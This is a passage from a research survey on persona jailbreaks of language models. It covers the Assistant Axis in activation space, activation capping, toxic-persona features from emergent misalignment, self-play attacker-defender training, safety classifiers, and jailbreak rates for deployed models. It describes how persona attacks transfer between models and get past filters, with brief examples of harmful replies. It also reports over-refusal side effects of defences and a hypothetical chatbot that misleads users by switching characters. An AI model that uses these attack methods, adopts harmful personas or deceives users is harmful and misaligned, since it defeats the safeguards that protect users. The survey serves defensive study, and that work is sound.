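| Pirate | −2 | −1 |
| Ghost | −4 | −2 |

These four points lie on one line, so a single number, the position along the line, describes each character as well as two did. Real role vectors don't line up this neatly, but a few directions still capture most of their differences. Accounting for 70% of the variance among role vectors took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These directions make up the persona space. They account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across a large sample of ordinary chat replies. The rest probably has more to do with subject matter and grammar.

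### Where the three maps agree

Lu and colleagues compared components across models by scoring every role on how closely its vector aligned with a component, then correlating one model's scores with another's. If the consultant scores high, the chef in the middle and the ghost low in both models, the correlation will be high.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
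| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | Close to 0 |

The first component runs from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the trickster to characters such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective beings, such as a hive or a swarm, to flawed individuals, such as a teenager or a procrastinator. Gemma's second component runs from informal roles, such as a bartender, to systematic ones, such as a theorist. The third is hard to interpret in all three models.

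The agreement on the first component is impressive, but the method made it more likely. All three models followed the same instructions and answered the same questions. The vectors are averages over the words of the replies, and a ghost uses different words from a consultant. Some of the correlation could therefore show only that the models agree about how ghosts talk, a much weaker claim than that they hold similar characters. All three had also been post-trained as Assistants, which alone could make the difference between the Assistant and the other characters the largest one.

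The comparison may also somewhat overstate the disagreement on later components. The method ranks components by how much spread they capture, so a direction that two models share could come second in one and fourth in the other, and comparing components of the same rank would miss it. The models agreed better when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as *calm* and *sarcastic*, in place of roles such as *hive* and *teenager*. The correlations for the first three components were all at least 0.70. The models may therefore represent traits more similarly than roles.

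### Computing the Assistant Axis

The researchers also recorded each model answering the questions as itself, to find the default Assistant on the map. On the first component, the Assistant lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range. On the others, it lay somewhere in the middle.

This suggested a more direct way to measure how much a model is acting as the Assistant:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors.

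For example, if the Assistant is at (5, 1) and the other characters average (0, 2), the axis is (5, −1). A reply's position along the axis is its projection onto it. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

A difference of means always produces a direction, whether or not the Assistant is a model's most distinctive character. The component analysis is better evidence that the Assistant is the most distinctive, because the researchers ran it without labeling which replies came from the Assistant. But in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama they mapped, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for work on other models.

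### Evidence from before post-training

If models learn these characters in pretraining, the same map should exist in a base model. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. Vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99 between the two versions.

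These figures are less informative than they look, because the base model did not write the replies. The researchers gave it text written by the post-trained Gemma and recorded its activations. Post-training had started from this base model, so the two versions should process the same text in much the same way. The result shows that a base model can distinguish a ghost's lines from a consultant's, but not that it would organise its own characters in the same way.

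In a separate test, the researchers took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions, adding a multiple of the axis to their activations as they generated text. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, they more often described helpful human occupations, such as therapist and consultant, and less often religious callings. They also described themselves as kinder and friendlier.

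This is better evidence of inheritance, because the axis affected the base models before anyone had trained them as assistants. In those models, however, it corresponded to a kind of helpful person, and the association with being an AI seems to have come later. Gemma's self-descriptions became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often.

The clearest evidence that models acquire character traits in pretraining comes from another pair of model families. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies of the model from many points in its pretraining. They used persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2025 to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is another difference of means:

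persona vector = average activation while showing a trait − average activation while showing its opposite.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a part. The researchers therefore described a character called Alex, set up a situation such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and let the model continue the text. Only continuations that showed the trait and made sense went into the average.

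They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. These vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Traits developed at different speeds. The evil direction was strong very early, while the humour direction had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. The earliest available checkpoint, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had usable vectors. However, evil vectors from most of Apertus's pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version, which matters for jailbreaks. The researchers tested four traits rather than whole characters, and moved vectors only between versions of the same model. Their experiment supports the view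 that pretraining creates directions for traits, but it doesn't test whether OLMo's evil Alex resembles Apertus's.

### The 2023 persona attacks on newer models

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the axis is related to jailbreaks, using 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions from the dataset by Shah's team. The attacks produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. They credit the attacks to the 2023 work, which predates all three models, so probably no one tuned the attacks to these models.

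As in 2023, much of the harm came from the character rather than the question. For example, when Qwen was playing a businessman known for tax evasion and was asked how best to reduce overhead costs, it recommended shell companies in tax havens.

The new success rates are higher than those of 2023, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because the judges and the questions both differed. GPT-4 labelled the 2023 replies without seeing the questions. The new judge, DeepSeek-V3, was given the question and a description of the harmful behaviour, and it graded each reply on a scale from outright refusal to easily usable information. It agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 replies. A change of judge alone could move the rates by tens of percentage points. The newer dataset also has about ten times as many questions.

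Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful replies in all three models, but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some of them. The models mostly kept answering, but harmlessly. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks to disrupt a business. After steering, it suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators. Qwen, playing a hacker, was asked how to avoid detection, and after steering it recommended strong passwords and multi-factor authentication.

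Zhang's evolved personas had done the reverse, removing refusals while adding little harm. So refusals don't seem to be the main thing keeping the Assistant's answers harmless. Steering also seems to change how a model interprets a question. While playing a human trafficker, Qwen interpreted a question about finding suitable targets as one about victims. After steering, it replied mostly with bland advice on recruiting employees. Those replies are safer, but partly because the model was no longer using the context of the conversation.

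Steering in the opposite direction made the attacks slightly more successful. The axis therefore has some causal influence on persona jailbreaks in three model families. This doesn't show that every successful persona works by moving a model along the axis, since steering could also counteract an attack that works in another way.

### Distance from the Assistant is not harmfulness

Lu and colleagues measured the link between character and harm with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, giving 2,750 openings. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The second reply was harmful more often when the first lay further from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

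Squaring these correlations gives 0.15 to 0.27, so distance from the Assistant accounts for only roughly a sixth to a quarter of the variation in harm. The particular role also matters a great deal. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. Harm very rarely followed replies that were close to the Assistant. A model's position on the axis can therefore indicate that it has stopped acting as the Assistant, but not which character it has adopted.

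The three models also took on different identities when steered away from the Assistant. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave them 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Unsteered models often answered that they were language models. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life. For example, in the role of an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma preferred nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split between human and nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to answer in mystical, theatrical prose.

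A persona prompt might transfer across three models by pushing each away from the Assistant, even if each then played a rather different character. The shared first component could explain why the same prompt moves all three away from it, but it can't establish that they share a villain character.

A model's position on the axis depends heavily on the user's latest message. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. The content of a user's message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

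An attack can wear off without anyone intervening. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

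### Activation capping

Constant steering affects every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore devised activation capping, which acts only when a model strays too far. If h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, a projection of 3 gives min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 does not change.

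The researchers set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their earlier recordings, and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies to the persona attacks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not get worse, and a few rose slightly. They reported no capping results for Gemma.

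A 60% reduction still leaves many successful attacks. A model that would otherwise give harmful replies 80% of the time, for example, would still give them 32% of the time. The figure may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold based on how well they performed on persona attacks and these same tests. When the researchers replayed several troubling conversations with capping, the models behaved better. Qwen, for instance, still played the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

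### One model, 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis again from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. In English, the new axis was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.964.

The axis pointed in a different direction in other languages. Its similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation explains only a little of the difference, since two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. Languages that appear less on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one. Yoo and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

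The axes still had something in common, since a tool that relates directions to words selected "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 of the languages. But the same model playing the same 30 roles can evidently represent the difference between those roles and the Assistant quite differently from one language to another. Part of the reason could be the translations, which GPT-5.6 Sol produced and no native speaker checked. Qwen may also play characters less well in languages it knows poorly. It fully took on the role in 82% of replies in widely used languages, but only 38% in the rarest.

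Qwen's ordinary Assistant activations lay above the English capping threshold only in English. A developer who used that threshold for every language would therefore alter normal replies in the other 30.

Steering was more robust. Yoo and colleagues tested a well-known jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot in nine languages. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of replies giving clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. When they steered away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points, so two directions can differ considerably and still have a similar effect on an attack.

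### Is there a single villain inside?

The angel and the demon differ in some way that the Assistant Axis does not capture, and researchers have looked for directions that do. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, influenced the bad behaviour especially strongly.

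*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family before and after training on risky financial advice, and found one feature that accounted for most of the resulting misbehaviour. Of all the features the method recovered, this one was the closest to a toxic-persona direction, but the cosine similarity was only 0.171. The match is weak, but it isn't an accident, since two random directions in a space of that size would usually score below 0.02. The feature was about equally close to a direction for refusal (0.175). These results suggest that transfer is more complicated than persona attacks switching on a toxic-persona feature that every model shares.

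*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the directions produced by training on bad code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Directions from the code data had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other when only the random seed differed. The similarity between code and medical advice directions was 0.18 to 0.30. The directions from different kinds of data shared a component but remained distinct.

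So even within one family, "the evil character" may be several characters with a little in common. But the experiments produced these characters by training, which changes a model's parameters, and a persona prompt doesn't. A prompt could therefore produce a more uniform evil character than bad training data does.

### How a persona changes an answer

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced some of the steps by which a persona changes Claude Haiku 3.5's replies. A position in persona space doesn't reveal these steps. The model normally gives the correct square root of 27, but when told to be a preschool student, it said that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks.

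The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to the reply. Although the prompt mentioned neither an age nor the word "child", features for "preschool student" activated others for young children and then for role-playing as a child, which strengthened a feature for saying "I don't know". A separate feature for hard problems also contributed, but it was inactive for the square root of 25, which Claude answered in the preschooler persona. With no persona prompt, amplifying a single feature for a child's speech made Claude say that it was five years old.

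In this case, the persona suppressed knowledge that the model had. This is one way GPT-4o could have deflected harmful requests under Zhang's evolved personas. A character may withhold an answer because the character wouldn't know it, whatever the Assistant's values are. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, and it is based on one graph for one prompt.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests that the Assistant doesn't disappear when a model plays someone else. It compared Gemma 3 4B replying as itself, replying as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story about a character. At the three depths examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

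One feature that makes the model acknowledge a user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from every persona, including the dog. Features for the Assistant's typical behaviour were almost always inactive in stories. The model therefore seems to treat "be a janitor" differently from "write about a janitor". When asked to be a janitor, it keeps many of the Assistant's habits and adds a janitor's manner and concerns. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* provides similar evidence. Its probe, trained to read the Assistant's preferences from activations, also partly predicted other personas' preferences.

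This fits the way some jailbroken models deflect like the Assistant, but none of Danilov's four personas was malicious. A character built to approve of crime might retain less of the Assistant than a friendly janitor does.

Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active when the model spoke as a character, in both role-play and stories. Suppressing these features brought back the Assistant, which then commented on the role instead of playing it. The features occasionally became active without a persona prompt, especially when a user expressed stress or anger, much as the models Lu studied had drifted in emotional conversations. Llama-3.1-8B had similar features, but it slid into character over several turns in response to emotional messages, while Gemma switched at once.

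## Generated attacks used for defence, and how current models fare

A developer can run generated attacks on its own model before anyone else does, then train the model to handle the ones that work. OpenAI used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and extended the filters around GPT-5.6 to cover them. Outside testers use similar tools. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of two Anthropic models against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests.

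Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks has limited value, because the model can learn to recognise those attacks and stay vulnerable to new ones. An attacker model trained against an unchanging target tends to settle on one trick that works. Self-play is meant to avoid both problems by training the attacker and defender together.

### One model on both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays both attacker and defender. In each round, it first acts as attacker and rewrites a plain request. Half of the requests are harmful, and the attacker tries to disguise them; the rest are harmless, and it tries to make them look suspicious. The model then replies as defender, without access to the attacker's reasoning. A judge labels the result, and reinforcement learning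 makes the moves that earned points more likely.

The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the reverse. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

| Request | Reply | Defender's points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply without a refusal | 1 − 1 = 0 |
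| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The attacker gets the same points with the sign reversed, plus a bonus for keeping the original request's intent. Under these rules, the old sailor's evasive answer about forging signatures gets no points. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, by contrast, would give some credit to a safe reply that was also useful.

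Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this game, the defender gives no harmful answers at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful answer scores below 0. The defender can guarantee a score of 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the score below 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof only covers harm that the judge recognises, and the trained models still gave some harmful replies, so training did not reach an equilibrium.

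Their closest test of persona attacks uses jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected from forums, many of which assign the model a character. The table shows how often those jailbreaks succeeded, along with two kinds of needless refusal, before and after self-play.

| Model | Success of forum jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of short questions that only sound dangerous |
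|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7% → 33.0% | 0.8% → 3.4% | 12.8% → 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% → 22.2% | 0.8% → 2.1% | 5.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.7% → 10.6% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 4.4% → 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% → 23.9% | 1.6% → 6.4% | 7.6% → 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its safeguards removed | 93.7% → 39.6% | 0.8% → 19.4% | 1.2% → 8.0% |

Self-play cut the success rate of the forum jailbreaks by about half or a little less in the four ordinary models. The models became slightly better at answering short questions that only sound dangerous, but they refused 1 to 5 percentage points more of the harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. People who write elaborate fiction or play games with a chatbot probably send more such requests than most users do.

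Other methods can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. One that Liu, Jiang and colleagues tried for comparison made Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly safe, but the model refused 99.6% of the short harmless questions. Self-play made the same model refuse 47% of the harmless requests that look like jailbreaks when the players couldn't reason privately before each move, compared with 6.4% when they could.

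Self-play can also worsen a model's ordinary answers. With self-play alone, the success rate of the forum jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B fell to 4.0%, but a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to GPT-4o's only 21% of the time, down from 37%. Mixing in examples of normal conversation brought the preference rate back to 38%, but jailbreak success rose to the 10.6% in the table.

Training against an evolving attacker protected Qwen2.5-14B from the forum jailbreaks no better than training on a fixed set of attacks with the same conversation examples. Those jailbreaks succeeded 10.4% of the time after training on fixed attacks, almost exactly the same rate as after self-play. Self-play worked better against a broader set of disguised requests, which succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. The success rate of PAIR's prompts, which often use scenarios,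 fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack that plans over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

The self-play attacker's tactics were more varied, though. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of its prompts, while an attacker trained against a fixed model used one tactic in 86.3% of its prompts.

### Replaying past failures

A model that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to handle older ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also have one model attack and defend, but keep a pool of its failures and return to them during training. The pool contains requests for which the attacker couldn't find a working jailbreak, and jailbreaks that the defender failed to resist. The program picks items to replay by

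priority = (1 − r) + c√(ln N ÷ (n + 1)),

where r is the model's latest reward on the item, n is its number of replays and N is the number of items in the pool. The rule is close to GPTFuzzer's, with the same role for c, but low scores now raise an item's priority. With 100 items and c = 0.5, a failure with a reward of 0.2 and nine replays has a priority of 0.80 + 0.34 = 1.14. One with a reward of 0.4 and no replays gets 0.60 + 1.07 = 1.67, so the program picks it first. Once the reward on an item is high enough, the item leaves the pool.

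Wang and colleagues report that the success rate of forum-style jailbreaks fell from 92.4% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 82.1% to 1.5% on Llama-3-8B. Replay contributed only a small part of the drop, since the rate on Qwen still fell to 4.3% without it.

The two methods can't be ranked by their final scores, although these figures look much better than the 22.2% that self-play achieved on the same Qwen model in the other experiment. The undefended model started at 92.4% in this test and at 39.0% in the other, even though both teams took their prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues, so the tests must have differed a great deal in their requests, prompts or scoring.

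The defences' side effects are also hard to compare. All the training requests in Wang's experiment were harmful, so nothing in the reward discouraged needless refusals. Afterwards the models refused about a quarter of the safe requests in a test of overcaution. Four other defences did worse, at 28% to 36%, but the comparison leaves out the undefended models, so the increase due to training is unknown. The training also lowered scores on school mathematics problems, from 91.6% to 87.2% for Qwen and from 84.5% to 75.3% for Llama.

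Self-play produces a capable attacker as well as a safer defender. Wang's attacker learned by playing against its own model, but what it learned also worked on other developers' models. Its prompts succeeded 59.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 44.0% on Gemini 2.0 and 31.5% on Claude 3.5. A team that publishes such a system for defence therefore has to consider who else might use the attacker.

### Filters around the model

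Self-play changes a model's parameters, and activation capping changes its activations as it runs. A filter is a separate classifier that leaves the model unchanged. It reads the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous.

A filter that reads only the prompt is fast but has little evidence to judge by. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used prompt-only filter caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts made for Llama-3-70B in tests. Reading the reply as well gives the filter more evidence, but only after the large model has used the computation needed to write it. Reply filters are particularly useful against personas, because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whichever character gives them.

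In 2025, Sharma and colleagues introduced Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which filter a language model's input and output. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. Sharma and colleagues started with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called the constitution, and had language models generate training examples of each, including forbidden requests disguised as jailbreaks. They used these generated attacks to train the filters instead of the model.

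On 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. An earlier, stricter version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by human testers, but it blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened the milder version to a public challenge, a participant found a universal jailbreak.

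The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates a reply together with the conversation that led to it. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. This version refused 0.05% of real traffic, so it wrongly blocked at most one request in 2,000.

Classifiers like these cover particular subjects, such as chemical weapons. A character who expresses contempt for foreigners is outside their scope, as are many of the replies that Shah and colleagues counted as successes in 2023. A filter can therefore block dangerous help very well without affecting whether a persona changes the views a model expresses.

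### Small models as an early warning

Cai and colleagues use transfer, which usually helps attackers, for defence. Before a prompt reaches the large model, a very small draft model writes 20 replies to it. A filter labels each draft as safe or unsafe, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% (at least four) are labelled unsafe. The quality of the drafts hardly matters because users never see them.

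This works because harmless prompts almost never lead even a poor model to write something dangerous. Jailbreaks made for large models don't always work on small ones, but they often produce at least a few unsafe drafts. The draft models in the final system had 125 million and 135 million parameters, compared with 70 billion in the largest Llama model they protected.

The better of the two draft models reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with a filter that read only the prompt. Most of that came from nonsense strings, where the reduction was 57%, compared with only 7.7% for AutoDAN's prompts, which are derived from a human-written role-play jailbreak. Compared with a filter that waited for the large model's reply, the draft model reduced the rate by 17.4% on average, but the results varied widely between attacks and models. The gain in speed was clearer, as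 catching an AutoDAN prompt aimed at Llama-3-70B took under a second instead of 101.6 seconds.

The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the ordinary filters. Those prompts were everyday writing, reasoning and knowledge questions. The system might wrongly block more than 2% of requests for crime fiction or villainous role-play, which would have been a harder test.

The smaller draft model, OPT-125M, is a base model with no safety training, so a jailbreak has no refusals to overcome. Its unsafe replies, like Dolly's in the early transfer tests, may show only that the model will continue almost any prompt. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the small model has learned the same characters as the large one.

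### Deployed models in late 2026

Laboratories now combine safety training with filters, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) makes the distinction unusually clear, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead.

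These filters were deliberately cautious at first. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at the June launch and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a classifier added by July blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early testing in November, the filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers them just as robust.

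None of these numbers is a general attack success rate. The 99% applies to a single technique, and the 55% counts interventions in normal use, where most people aren't attacking anything. The model's own safety training may also be slightly less effective than before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes "some noticeable slippage" on the system card's measures of harmlessness, though most scores remained very high.

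People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The company has since proposed a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. SecurityBrief UK explains that the scale considers how much capability the attacker gains and how broadly, so a jailbreak that provides little capability should score low. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

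OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the gain to new training methods. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5% of requests, but some of its replies to them may have been harmless.

OpenAI saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the next release, GPT-6.2, and adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

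SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares the model with and without its filters. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, asked it for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. An early version with its biology filters off refused only 2.1% of the requests, while comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. Some replies did not fully comply, because they replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless before helping. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an update that refused 100% of the requests with the filters still off. With production filters on, every version refused 100%.

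SecureBio made these requests directly, without a jailbreak, so the 100% doesn't measure resistance to personas. The other figures don't isolate persona attacks either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its jailbreak tests into static and multi-turn ones, which doesn't separate persona attacks from others, such as ciphers. The best figures for persona attacks still come from open-weight models without filters. These include the three models that Lu and colleagues tested, on which attacks from the 2023 work succeeded at least 65% of the time.

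In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That comparison predates the models above and combines different kinds of jailbreak.

### What a low success rate leaves undecided

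When a persona attack fails on a deployed model, the model may have stayed in its role as the Assistant. It may also have taken on the character and declined anyway, as a decent character would. Or it may have written what the attacker wanted, and a filter blocked it. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the user gets nothing harmful in any of them.

SecureBio's results show that testing only the filtered product can miss a large change in the model. With the filter in place, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request both before and after OpenAI's update, even though the underlying model went from almost never refusing to always refusing.

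It is similarly unclear what safety training changes inside the model. Both self-play methods reward the defender for its final reply, whichever character seems to be speaking. Training could therefore keep the model in its role as the Assistant, or it could let the model play the villain but teach it to refuse in that role. Either change could explain why jailbreak success on the Llama model without safeguards fell from 93.7% to 39.6%.

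A failed search is also weak evidence that no persona would work. Testers who tried only Zhang's original characters on GPT-4o, and not the evolved ones, would have judged the model much more resistant to personas than it was.

Researchers would need the unfiltered replies and the activations behind them to tell these cases apart. They could use the axis that Lu and colleagues found to measure how far a persona prompt moves a model from the Assistant before and after self-play training. If the prompt moved the model just as far after training but the harmful replies disappeared, the model could still take on the character. If the prompt barely moved the model, training would have made the character harder to bring out, though a different prompt might still do so.

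## Whether transfer shows that models learned the same characters

When one persona prompt works on several models, they may all have learned the same characters. The relevant experiments used different methods to search for prompts and different measures of success.

| Experiment | Search | Measure of success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | None: GPT-4 wrote each persona prompt once | Any harmful content | 36% to 61% of replies on models from three developers |
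| GPTFuzzer | Variants of 77 human-written templates | At least one of five templates works | More than 60% of questions on GPT-4, 90% on Claude 2 |
| AutoDAN | Variants of one human-written role-play prompt | No refusal phrases | From Vicuna: 71% of requests on Guanaco, 6% on Llama-2 |
| PAIR | New prompts for each request, often role-play | A judge's label | From GPT-4: 71% of successful prompts on Vicuna, at most 2% on Llama-2 and Claude |
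| Zhang and colleagues | Blends and rewordings of 35 fictional characters | Refusals and harmful content, separately | Refusals of direct requests fell by 12 to 98 points, harmful replies rose by 1 to 9 |
| Angell and colleagues | None: 33 fixed strategies, few with a character | How well strength on one model predicts success on another | Strong between similar models, uneven between dissimilar ones |
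| Lu and colleagues | None: persona prompts from Shah's team | Harmful content, judged alongside the question | 65% to 89% of replies in three newer families |

The argument from these results to shared characters has three premises:

1. Persona attacks often work on model families that nobody wrote them for.
2. The best explanation is that the models share persona structure, meaning that they represent similar characters and arrange them in similar ways.
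3. The models acquired this structure in pretraining, from much the same human writing.

The first premise is true if "often" doesn't have to mean "usually", since the table includes near-total failures as well as successes. The second premise is much more doubtful. It is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well the other explanations account for transfer.

### The persona selection model

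The argument is based on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. This theory holds that post-training selects the Assistant from the many characters a model learned in pretraining, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

This view helps explain some odd results. One team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then used German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In other experiments, training on insecure code led to general bad behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, only if the prompts hadn't requested such code. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is probably careless or malicious, while one who adds them on request may only be following instructions. The toxic-persona feature that OpenAI's researchers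 found is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

On this view, a persona prompt is evidence about who is speaking, and the model shifts towards the characters that fit it. The theory describes a single model, so explaining transfer also requires assuming that two models trained on similar text will treat the same words as evidence for similar characters.

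Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory covers. At one extreme, the network could have aims of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it could have no aims and simply run the characters, as an operating system runs programs. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character lies but the chatbot as a whole still misleads the user.

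Refusals might also depend on a mechanism separate from the characters. An attack that gets past this mechanism could then transfer even between models whose characters have little in common.

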